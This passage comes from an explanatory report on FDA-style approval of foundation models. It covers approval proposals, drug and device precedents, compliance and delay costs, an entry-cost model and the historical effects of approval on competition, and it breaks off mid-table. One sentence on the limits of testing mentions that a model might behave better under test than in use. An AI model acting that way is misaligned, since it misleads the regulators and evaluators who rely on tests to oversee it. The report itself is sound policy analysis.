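# How FDA-style approval would affect access to foundation models, their price and who shares in their benefits

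## What is FDA-style approval, and how would it apply to foundation models?

FDA-style approval is a proposed way to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). A developer would have to test a new model as the rules require, and a regulator would use the results to decide whether the developer could release it. The name comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Most proposals concern foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on broad data, can do many tasks and serve as the base for other products. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the usual example when the idea became prominent in 2023. Some proposals cover only frontier models, which are foundation models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones.

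In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, recommended reviewing foundation models before release. Such a review might keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would also take time and money, and part of that burden could fall on people who had hoped to use the model or compete with its maker. The Institute left open how approval would affect the models' "accessibility, affordability and sharing their benefits".

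### From developer to user

Several parties handle a foundation model before most people use it. The developer gathers data, buys or rents computing power and trains the model. A host then makes it available. Often the developer hosts the model itself, on servers it controls, and lets customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters, or weights, on a platform such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download, run and modify them. A downstream developer builds a product on the model, such as a program that drafts letters for a housing office. It may first fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The user often deals only with the finished product.

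Risks can enter at any of these points. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a chatbot may repeat racial stereotypes because of its training data, the way the developer cleaned that data or what users can ask for. A regulator that holds back one foundation model also holds back every product that would be built on it. If a problem appears after release, a developer can correct or withdraw a model it serves through an API, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

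### How the FDA reviews drugs and devices

Under a 1906 law, federal officials could act against adulterated or mislabelled drugs only after they had gone on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety to the FDA before they sold a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that a drug works.

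A company with a new drug now starts with laboratory and animal studies, which must show that the compound is safe enough to try on people. It then asks the FDA for permission to begin human trials, and an ethics board reviews the plan as well. Company and agency agree in advance on the endpoints, the outcomes by which they will judge the drug. The trials usually come in phases of growing size:

- Phase 1 involves fewer than 100 people, lasts several months and looks at safety and dosage.
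- Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, lasts up to two years and looks at efficacy and side effects.
- Phase 3 involves up to 3,000 volunteers, lasts one to four years and looks at efficacy and adverse reactions.

The company then files an application with its results. The FDA's review takes six to ten months, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models. During the review, officials can inspect the company's records and sites and consult an advisory committee of scientists, patients and others. They may approve the drug or ask for more evidence. After approval, the company must report adverse events, and the agency can require further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

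Medical devices follow a similar path, and the depth of review depends on their risk. Class I devices carry low risk, Class II devices carry medium risk, and Class III devices can cause severe harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute illustrates the review of a Class III device with a hypothetical program that guides a robotic arm to a patient's vein to draw blood. The maker agrees on the risk class with the FDA and documents its data, algorithms and internal tests. Animal studies would usually not apply to such a program. With the FDA's consent, the maker then tests the software on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, aiming for 98 per cent accuracy. It submits the results, the intended uses and a comparison of benefits and risks. It can also submit a plan of expected software changes, and it then needs new approval for a new use but not for updates within the plan.

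Only about 2 per cent of medical software falls into Class III, so most of it never goes through full review. Many devices take a lighter route called 510(k), after a section of the food and drug law, in which the maker compares the new device with a similar one already on the market, known as the predicate. Each generation of a device may resemble the one before it, but over time the devices can drift away from the product that the FDA first examined, a problem that researchers call predicate creep. Foundation models also come in successive versions, so the burden on developers would depend largely on whether a regulator required a full review of each new version or a comparison with the last one.

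### Testing joined to a veto

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this kind of system "approval regulation." Their definition has two essential parts. A regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether to allow or veto that step.

Several other kinds of rule have only one of the two, or neither. A disclosure rule makes a developer report its test results but lets the developer decide whether to release the model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 worked this way for certain tests on powerful models, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An audit brings in an outside examiner, but unless it comes with a veto, the developer can release the model despite a bad report. Liability is enforced through the courts after harm has occurred. The prospect of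 paying damages may make a developer careful, but no official has to approve the release beforehand. Governments can combine all of these, as they do with medicines. A company with an approved drug must still report side effects and can still be sued.

Firms test more when a regulator can veto a product based on the results, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than they would have gathered for their own purposes. They also have an incentive to stay on good terms with the agency, since a poor reputation could delay all their later products. This incentive is strong in medicine because the newest products, still under patent, earn the most. AI developers release new models often, so they would have a similar incentive.

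Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the expense of approval comes from the experiments done before the decision, rather than from the decision itself. A regulator could answer every application within a week, and approval would still be very expensive if the required tests took a year.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal

The Ada Lovelace Institute would place its main approval check just before a developer makes a foundation model widely available to businesses and consumers. It chose this point because risks spread most easily from there, and a fault becomes much harder to remove once thousands of products rely on the model. The developer would submit its own test results and internal audits, along with third-party audits and the results of red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Regulators could add a sandbox trial, which is a small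 release under real but controlled conditions.

The developer would have to show that its model is safe, whereas today someone else generally has to show that a model does harm. If the evidence left the regulator unsure, the model would stay off the market. The regulator would make the final decision, with advice from independent experts and members of the public in doubtful cases.

The Institute accepts that there are no settled standards yet for such a decision. It therefore suggests starting with lighter requirements, mainly transparency and exploratory tests, and moving to fixed thresholds as the regulator learns more. In the meantime, developers could use staged release, giving a model first to a small vetted group and later to the public.

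A downstream developer could build on an approved model without seeking approval again, unless its product served a high-risk or critical sector. An energy company, for example, would still need its own regulator's consent to run part of its network with an approved model, though the earlier approval would make that consent easier to get. Substantial changes to the model could also lead to further checks. The Institute did not decide whether every foundation model should need approval or only those with the greatest potential effect on society.

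The Institute warns that expensive review under its own FDA-style model could reduce the number of foundation model developers and favour the big ones. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which it says leaves much of the field to large companies and can lead to monopolies, high prices and a concentration of research on the most profitable products. It therefore suggests lighter duties and practical help for small firms. The warning carries some weight because the Institute drew on interviews with 20 experts, many of whom, it says, may strongly support the FDA model. But the argument rests on an analogy, and the cost of a clinical trial is a poor guide to the cost of testing a foundation model.

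### A more detailed procedure

*Certified Safe* works out the procedure in much more detail, although it borrows mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover any model whose planned training takes more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. No model had crossed that compute threshold when the proposal appeared. An imaginary Federal AI Administration would oversee five phases:

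1. **Ideation.** The developer reports how much computing power it intends to use. Projects below the threshold normally leave the process here.
2. **Before training.** The developer applies for a Training Authorization. It must describe the model and its data, give a timeline, forecast the model's abilities at set checkpoints, and explain its safety measures and the security of its data centres.
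3. **Training.** The agency compares the model's abilities at each checkpoint with the forecast, and can pause the run if they are far ahead of it. Meanwhile the two sides draw up a Certification Basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet, and a plan of experiments to test each one.
4. **Compliance.** The developer runs the experiments and argues from the results that the model meets every requirement. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests.
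5. **After deployment.** The developer keeps testing the model, reports incidents and admits inspectors. The agency can suspend or revoke its approval.

The compliance phase ends with a Model Deployment Card, which states the conditions under which the developer may offer the model. Any other deployment would be illegal. Approval could therefore be partial. A developer whose model fails a requirement for public release could ask to deploy it in a narrower setting, where it would reach only some users.

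The approval process in *Certified Safe* also starts much earlier than the Ada Lovelace Institute's, chiefly because someone could steal a dangerous model as soon as it was trained. A developer would need permission before it had a model to sell. The Institute asks for advance notice of large training runs, but the veto it proposes applies at release.

The proposal says certification could become "prohibitively burdensome" for small firms or new entrants, but classes this as a "shallow" challenge, one that policymakers should be able to solve fairly readily. That is easier to accept while the compute threshold exempts small firms altogether. However, the proposal classes the decay of the threshold as a "deep" challenge. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing power, and a regulator that lowered the threshold to keep up would start to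 regulate smaller firms.

### The conditions for approval to work

Drug approval depends on conditions that people in medicine tend to take for granted. Carpenter and Ezell identify six, and the table compares each with the state of frontier AI as they described it in 2024.

| Condition | In medicine | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | The law defines a new molecule or a Class III device | Weak: small changes can alter a model's risks, and it is unclear when a changed model counts as new |
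| Identifiable firms | A known sponsor files each application | Largely met for the original developers, much less so for the many firms that deploy or modify their models |
| Measurable risk | Doctors know the main harms, and large trials show how often they occur | Mostly unmet |
| Observable testing | Companies register their trials, and outside clinics and statisticians take part | Mostly unmet: developers document their tests unevenly and share little |
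| Observable development | Selling an unapproved drug at scale is hard to hide, partly because insurers pay for listed products | Partly met: the largest training runs need data centres that a regulator could monitor |
| A supportive industry and institutions | The number of firms is manageable, and doctors, insurers and courts help to police the market | Partly met: few firms train frontier models, but no established profession controls their use |

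Carpenter and Ezell regard measurement and enforcement as the greatest obstacles. An FDA reviewer knows to look for liver damage, because many drugs strain the liver and decades of research have shown how to measure the damage. Nobody has a full list of what could go wrong with a frontier model, and nobody can say how likely many of the known risks are. Red teams tend to look for failures that people have already imagined. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had the same defect, since they did not allow for a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

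Enforcement is difficult even for an old and powerful regulator. Companies whose drugs the FDA approved in 2008 promised 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. AI models can also be modified after review, so a regulator may examine one thoroughly and know nothing about the version that a downstream developer fine-tunes a month later, particularly if the weights are open.

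*Certified Safe* is more hopeful that FDA-style approval would suit foundation models. It points out that frontier developers all work through much the same stages and that few of them can pay for the largest training runs, so a regulator would have a small number of similar projects to follow. Carpenter and Ezell also see an advantage in having few firms, and suspect that approval may even depend on it. But *Certified Safe* counts two measurement problems among its deep challenges, namely writing a complete list of safety requirements and proving that a model meets them. The two works therefore differ less than their tone suggests, since both find the firms fairly easy to identify and the risks hard to measure.

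Neither treats the difficulty as permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to mature, alongside pharmacology and statistics. Until something similar happened for AI, a regulator would have to rely heavily on its own judgement. Developers could not be sure which evidence would satisfy it or how long a decision would take. A small developer with one model and little cash would find a long wait harder to survive than a large developer.

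### Access, affordability and the sharing of benefits

The Ada Lovelace Institute's open question covers three outcomes, which need not change together. Access means who can use a model and when. Affordability means what users pay, whether for a subscription, API requests or the computers to run an open-weight model. Sharing of benefits means how the gains spread across firms, countries and income groups.

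Access, price and the distribution of benefits are separate outcomes, so evidence that approval harms or helps one is not yet evidence about the others. A regulator might allow only vetted laboratories to use a model, which would restrict access even if the developer charged nothing. It might approve another model for everyone, but the price might be more than most schools could pay. A third model could be cheap and open to all while most of the profit went to two or three companies in one country.

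The FDA's review mostly concerns whether a product may go on sale and for what use. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the agency gives less attention to cost barriers than some health bodies elsewhere, such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. An AI regulator that worked the same way would have no direct control over prices or profits, but it would affect them through testing costs, delays and the number of competitors that remained.

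### Who has backed or rejected the idea

Proposals to regulate AI like drugs predate ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt published "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, and in 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two co-authors argued in *Wired* for drug-style trials of AI algorithms. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, asked senators for a licensing regime. The next month Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, told a Senate hearing that the first priority was to review the safety of AI systems before their wide release, "like we use with the FDA". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported licences and risk assessments before deployment, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan framework that September. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, also called for FDA-style oversight.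 Supporting licensing did not always mean supporting the whole FDA model, since a licence can exist without a programme of required experiments.

Opposition formed just as fast. Carpenter and Ezell write that libertarian writers and organisations objected to the idea in 2023, many of them arguing that self-regulation, duties of care and lawsuits could deal with the harms. Other critics doubted that a government could run a licensing system for AI competently.

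In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, compared the review of AI models with the review of drugs. The White House later denied that it would create an "FDA for AI". In October Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval.

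## What would approval cost a developer, and why would small developers feel it more?

No one has measured the cost of getting a foundation model approved. The available figures come from tests that developers already run, from estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act, and from what companies spend to get drugs and medical devices through FDA review. Several of these figures come from groups with a stake in the answer.

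A developer would have to pay for seven things:

- safety tests, including red teaming
- audits by outside examiners
- documentation, and the staff who write it and deal with the regulator
- infrastructure secure enough to protect the model from theft
- the regulator's fees
- delay, which costs sales and leaves staff and computers waiting
- the risk of refusal, after which the developer may never recover what it has spent

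The first five are mostly fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with sales. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon costs about the same for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million, so it takes a larger share of revenue from a developer with low sales. The cost of delay does grow with sales, because a developer that sells more loses more by waiting.

### Safety tests and red teaming

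The cheapest tests are automated benchmarks, sets of tasks that a computer can score. One project spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 per model, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face community article. A single run of one benchmark on a frontier model can cost $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives similar prices for programming benchmarks, from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200 per pass. Developers may repeat such tests dozens of times while they work on a model. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year.

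A regulator might want much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by mxschons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, estimates the cost of testing a model for misuse with the statistical confidence of a drug trial. It uses the "rule of three". If *n* independent attempts to misuse a model all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3/*n* of such attempts would succeed. Showing that the success rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 failed attempts. If each attempt represents a group with $1 million to spend, the trial costs $3 billion, about 100 times as much as a large drug trial.

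That is an extreme case. Tests against amateurs would be much cheaper, and an online game in which people try to trick a model has already drawn more than a million sessions. But answering the same question about misuse could cost a developer anywhere from a few thousand dollars to more than its whole business is worth, depending on the standard of proof the regulator required.

Large developers already employ many of the people they would need to test their models for approval. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that developers had done 68 per cent of the evaluations in-house. A small developer without a testing team would have to hire one or buy the tests from outside.

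### What the EU estimates cover

The most detailed estimate for foundation models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, priced a draft of the law that would have required developers to test and document their models before release. It calculated three costs:

- **Internal evaluation.** Five people work full time for three months at San Francisco salaries, which costs about €362,500. The work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute.
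- **External evaluation.** Outside experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month. The evaluator also charges a flat €30,000 for support, and the developer's own staff spend time helping.
- **Documentation and quality management.** These cost €360,000 per model, mostly for a system of written procedures by which the developer checks its own work. The figure rests on the European Commission's estimates for other AI systems.

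The table gives the results for three sizes of model, with the costs rounded.

| Training compute | Total investment | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality | Total compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
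| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

Investment grows about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compliance cost less than doubles. The Future Society concluded that the cost was negligible and recommended stricter rules. That seems fair for the companies it had in mind. It found only six private developers with models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, including Google and Microsoft.

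Compliance would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. The Future Society assumed that every developer buys its own chips and spends €41 million a year on staff, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. A start-up that rented computers and spent €5 million in all would spend about 16 per cent of its budget on the same €824,000 of compliance work. It might pay even more if it did not already do red teaming, because The Future Society counted only the work that the law would add to developers' existing red teaming.

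The estimate also leaves out much of what makes FDA-style approval expensive, including delay and secure infrastructure. It allows for failed evaluations, with a 10 per cent chance of failure for the smallest model and 90 per cent for the largest, but assumes that every model passes on the second try. The final AI Act also differs from the draft.

Other estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act cover particular AI systems, such as a program for a high-risk use, not the foundation models they are built on. Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost for a high-risk system at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 per cent of a system's total cost. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models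 gives no figure for their developers, but it warns that assessing and reducing the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

### Audits, staff and security

Outside audits could cost more than The Future Society allowed for if a regulator wanted more thorough ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing whole companies as well as their models, with deep, secure access to unpublished information such as the models' inner workings, details of training and governance records. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at higher levels they see more confidential material and take less on trust. Because developers keep changing their models, an audit can be out of date within days or weeks. The paper therefore recommends continuous monitoring between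 the deeper reviews, which would make auditing a permanent expense.

Staff are a permanent expense too. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulated companies often have to set up a department to deal with the regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic already have teams that document their work on catastrophic risks, but Carpenter and Ezell expect smaller organisations to have fewer resources for rigorous compliance and reporting. If a downstream developer needed its own approval, the original developer might also withhold information about the model that the tests require.

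NTIA's *Required evaluations*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, lists the cost to smaller businesses and the lack of standards among the arguments against compulsory evaluation. The lack of standards can add to the cost, because a developer that does not know what the regulator will accept may pay for tests it turns out not to need. A large developer can use what it learns from its first application in later ones, but a small developer may only ever submit one.

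The cost of secure infrastructure is the hardest to estimate because it depends on which attackers the developer must keep out. mxschons describes a RAND scale of attackers that runs from amateurs with about $1,000 to states with $1 billion. A small developer might rent secure servers more cheaply than it could build them, but few suppliers might offer protection against a hostile state if the regulator required it.

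### The FDA's fees

The regulator's fees are easier to establish, at least in medicine. The figures below apply from October 2026 to September 2027 and come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* for devices and its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* for drugs. Premarket approval (PMA) is the full review for Class III devices.

| Application | Fee |
|---|---|
| New drug, with clinical data | $4,600,753 |
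| New drug, without clinical data | $2,300,376 |
| Class III device (PMA) | $636,732 |
| Change to an approved Class III device, panel-track | $509,386 |
| Change to an approved Class III device, 180-day | $95,510 |
| Device similar to one on the market (510(k)) | $28,653 |

Device makers also pay $13,785 a year to register each establishment, and qualifying small businesses pay about a quarter of the standard fee for most applications. The fees for changes matter for AI because developers update their models often. A developer that made four changes a year at the 180-day rate would pay about $382,000 in fees, before the cost of any new tests.

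The FDA sets its user fees by comparing the resources it needs with the number of applications it expects, as RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* explains. An AI regulator that used the same method would spread its costs over few applicants. If it needed $50 million a year from fees and expected 20 applications, the fee for each would be $2.5 million.

### What companies spend before the decision

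The best figures for complex medical devices fit Carpenter and Ezell's point that most of the expense comes before the decision. In *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US*, Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues (2022) estimate that developing a new Class III treatment device costs $54 million on average. They built their cost model from trial registries, FDA records, commercial data on trial costs and interviews with nine experts. Clinical studies account for about 60 per cent of the cost, earlier work for 37 per cent, and the FDA's review stage for 3 per cent, or $1.9 million.

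They then allowed for failures and the cost of capital. A small early study costs $1.4 million, for example, but only 29.2 per cent of devices that reach this stage are eventually sold. A company must pay for more than three such studies, on average, for every device that reaches the market, which raises the expected cost to $4.9 million. Investors also want a return on money they cannot get back for years, which raises the expected cost to $10 million. The same method raises the total cost of developing a device from $54 million to $522 million and reduces the review stage's share to 0.5 per cent.

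Only part of this cost comes from regulation. A careful company would build a prototype and try it on patients even without the FDA, and nobody knows how much less it would spend. Other estimates of device costs vary widely, partly because they count different things.

*FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), an industry survey supported by groups representing device makers and venture capitalists, covered more than 200 companies, most of them small. The trade magazine ODT reported that companies spent an average of $31 million to get a device through the 510(k) route and attributed $24 million of that to the FDA's requirements. For premarket approval (PMA), they spent an average of $94 million and attributed $75 million of it to the FDA.

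The FDA's estimates for laboratory tests, cited in *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics*, are much lower, but the paper adds that outside surveys suggest manufacturers spend far more. The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care*, which argues for lighter regulation, gives figures for medical software but does not explain how it reached them.

| Source | 510(k) | Class III or PMA | What the figure covers |
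|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, cited in *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics* | $0.25 million | $4.4 million | Compliance for one laboratory test |
| Cato Institute | A few hundred thousand dollars | Tens of millions of dollars | Filings, tests and FDA compliance for a basic software device or a complex Class III device |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Not estimated | $54 million | All development of a treatment device before launch |
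| *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* | $31 million | $94 million | All spending, as reported by the companies |

The highest cost figure for a 510(k), a type of FDA submission for medical devices, is more than 100 times the lowest, so people could use device figures to argue that FDA-style approval would be either cheap or ruinous for AI developers. The lower figures are probably a better guide to the cost of a review that mostly uses existing test results, though the higher ones would become relevant if a regulator required something like a clinical trial.

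### The cost of delay

A model loses value while it awaits approval, because better models keep appearing. Suppose a finished model could earn steadily for 12 months and then earn nothing. A 90-day review would use up about 25 per cent of that period, and a 30-day review about 8 per cent.

The real delay could be much longer or shorter. In Sertkaya and colleagues' sample, the FDA took an average of 17.4 months to review a Class III device, so a model with a 12-month life would be worthless before the decision. The FDA aims to decide within 320 days on applications that go to an advisory committee. However, as *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products* explains, each request for more information can "stop the clock", which can add weeks or months.

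Outside testers of frontier models have worked much faster. miclchen collected the published cases in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with the help of an AI model, and checked some by hand. In those cases, testers of recent models got access between three working days and about four weeks before release. The EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. But Apollo Research, which had an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for less than two weeks, declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long to develop.

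The 12-month assumption matters as much as the length of the review. The table shows the share of a model's earnings that each delay would remove.

| Earning life after the model is finished | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 99% |
| 6 months | 16% | 49% |
| 12 months | 8% | 25% |
| 24 months | 4% | 12% |

Recent models have kept the lead for much less than 12 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By 16 June, Claude Opus 4.8 had passed it on the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, and Claude Fable 5, which customers could not use at the time, ranked higher still. On 9 September, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, shared first place on the company's coding index, which measures something different from the main index. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 after 73 days. If a 90-day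 review of Opus 4.5 had begun on its release date, Opus 4.6 would have come out before the review ended.

But a model can keep earning money after it loses the lead. In June GPT-5.5 was only one point behind Opus 4.8, and customers may stay with an older model because it is cheaper or because they have built products on it. Twelve months may therefore be a reasonable guess for how long a model earns money, even though it is far too long for how long a model leads. A small developer's model may never lead, and how long it earned money would then depend on how soon a rival did the same job better or more cheaply.

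Earnings don't have to be steady either. If they started high and fell evenly to zero over the 12 months, a 90-day delay would remove about 43 per cent of them. The loss would be the same if they started at zero and rose evenly as customers adopted the model. Adoption could not begin until the release, so the developer would lose the last and most profitable 90 days.

All these figures assume that the delay does not change the date when the model becomes obsolete. That is realistic if rivals are exempt, get faster reviews or sell from countries without such a rule. But if every rival also waited 90 days, the model's replacements would arrive 90 days later too. Each developer would start earning later but lose little of the time its model can sell. So delay would hurt a small developer most if its review took longer than its competitors' reviews.

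### When entry is worth the cost

These costs can be put into a simple condition. A firm should enter the market if

**p × V > F + W**

where:

- **p** is the chance of approval.
- **V** is the profit left after the delay: what the model would earn over the rest of its life, minus the cost of running it.
- **F** is the fixed compliance cost, including tests, audits, documents, security and fees.
- **W** is the cost of waiting, such as salaries and idle computers. It leaves out lost sales, because V already allows for them.

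The condition applies to a firm that has already trained its model. A firm that has not trained one yet must add the training cost to the right-hand side, because it could not sell the model if approval were refused.

A hypothetical fixed approval cost of $10 million would equal half a year's sales for a firm with $20 million in yearly revenue, but less than five hours' sales for one with $20 billion.

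Suppose that all the smaller firm's revenue comes from one model with a 12-month life, and that 60 cents of every dollar remains after running costs. Without any review it would make $12 million. Suppose also that waiting costs it $500,000 a month, close to the $520,000 that companies in the 2010 device survey reported for a stalled 510(k). For the chance of approval, 80 per cent is a convenient figure, since Sertkaya and colleagues used an approval rate of 80.5 per cent for Class III applications. The small firm's choices would then look like this:

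| Review | Chance of approval | p × V | F + W | Enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100% | $12.0 million | $10.0 million | Yes |
| 30 days | 100% | $11.0 million | $10.5 million | Yes |
| 30 days | 80% | $8.8 million | $10.5 million | No |
| 90 days | 100% | $9.0 million | $11.5 million | No |
| 90 days | 80% | $7.2 million | $11.5 million | No |

A 90-day wait or a one-in-five chance of refusal would be enough to keep this firm out. The fixed cost alone would not, and the firm could also bear a short delay if it were certain of approval.

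The large firm enters in every case. With the same margin, a 90-day review and an 80 per cent chance of approval, its expected profit is $7.2 billion. Even if waiting costs it a thousand times as much as it costs the small firm, its costs come to $1.51 billion. Its largest loss is the $3 billion of profit it would have made during the review, about 300 times the fixed cost. A large developer would therefore have much more reason to push for fast decisions than for cheap tests.

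The small firm's result depends heavily on the $10 million fixed cost. With a 90-day review and an 80 per cent chance of approval, the firm would enter if that cost were below about $5.7 million. The Future Society's estimates of roughly €1 million are well below that, but they cover one review of one model. If the firm had to pay $1.5 million for each of four versions a year, the total would be $6 million and the firm would stay out.

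The condition also assumes that a firm cares only about the average outcome. If the regulator refused the small firm's model after a 90-day review, the firm would lose $11.5 million, more than half its yearly revenue, and would have nothing else to sell. A large firm could keep selling its older models and apply again. Some small developers might therefore stay out even when the condition favors entry.

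## What did approval do to competition, prices and access in the industries the FDA regulates?

In medicine, stricter approval has usually meant fewer new products and fewer new firms. Its effect on prices has varied much more. Prices rose steeply when the FDA removed an approved product's rivals, and fell when Congress let later firms rely on evidence that an earlier firm had paid for. The trials the FDA required also produced knowledge that doctors used, so having fewer products to choose from did not always leave patients worse off.

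### New drugs after the 1962 law

The 1962 law required proof that a drug works, gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people, and removed a 180-day limit on the agency's time to object to a new drug. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) counts new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

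To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962. In the model, companies develop more drugs when they expect the market to grow, and fewer when they already have about as many as the market can support. The model forecast about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, almost the same as the earlier average, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law.

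The estimated effect of the law depends heavily on that forecast, which rests on only 15 yearly observations. Introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and Peltzman's model implied that this low was temporary. If introductions had stayed at 27 a year without the law, the law would explain a fall of about 40 per cent, rather than the roughly 60 per cent implied by the forecast. Critics gave reasons to doubt a full recovery. Chemists might have used up the easier discoveries of the post-war years, and thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere. New drugs also became scarcer in countries that had not passed such a law.

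A comparison with Britain helps separate the law's effect from these wider trends. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a fall of 54 per cent relative to Britain. Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66 per cent for 1966–71. He thought the British comparison understated the law's effect, because many firms that sold new drugs in Britain also sold in the United States and might abandon a drug that could not repay the cost of American trials. Science and foreign trends probably explain part of the fall, but the law seems to have had a large effect.

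Fewer new drugs would be good news if the missing ones did not work. Peltzman tested this by tracking demand for drugs after they went on sale. If companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs would have fallen faster than demand for drugs the FDA had checked, as doctors learned from experience. Peltzman found that patients saved much less by avoiding useless drugs under the 1962 law than they lost by having fewer useful ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. This estimate leaves out any gain in safety.

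Patients seem to have lost more from missing drugs than from higher prices. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, Peltzman estimated that weaker competition cost consumers $50 million a year, and that the sickness and death the missing drugs could have prevented cost $300 million to $400 million.

The companies that kept developing drugs also aimed at larger markets. The typical market that an important new drug entered accounted for 1.82 per cent of all prescriptions before the law and 3.49 per cent afterwards. Peltzman suggested that fixed compliance costs might be the reason, since a company can spread them over more sales if its drug treats a common illness. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. They considered tighter regulation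 a major cause of the higher costs and risks of developing drugs.

### Entry and prices in medical devices

Medical devices allow better comparisons than drugs because the FDA applies different rules to different types of device and sometimes changes those rules. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first device of a new kind with those that followed it. The first device spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review, which implies roughly 28 months for the first and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds up to at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

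Stern found that a device's novelty had little to do with how long its review took, so officials' need to understand a new technology explains little of the first applicant's longer wait. Reviews became much shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines. In a conference version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, which used approvals from 1977 to 2007, later applicants' review times fell by about 40 per cent when procedural uncertainty was lower. The first applicant was therefore delayed while the FDA worked out what to ask for, and its competitors benefited through shorter reviews.

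Small firms seem to have avoided entering first. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 per cent lower among first entrants than among followers. This may be because small firms could not afford the longer wait, though they may also have lacked the money to invent a new kind of device.

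Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device into a less strictly regulated class. Some went from Class III to Class II, which in most cases replaced full review with the 510(k) comparison. Others went from Class II to Class I, where a maker generally only has to register its facility. Rogers compared each group with similar devices whose class had not changed. The reclassified devices and their comparison groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that reclassification caused the later differences.

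| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
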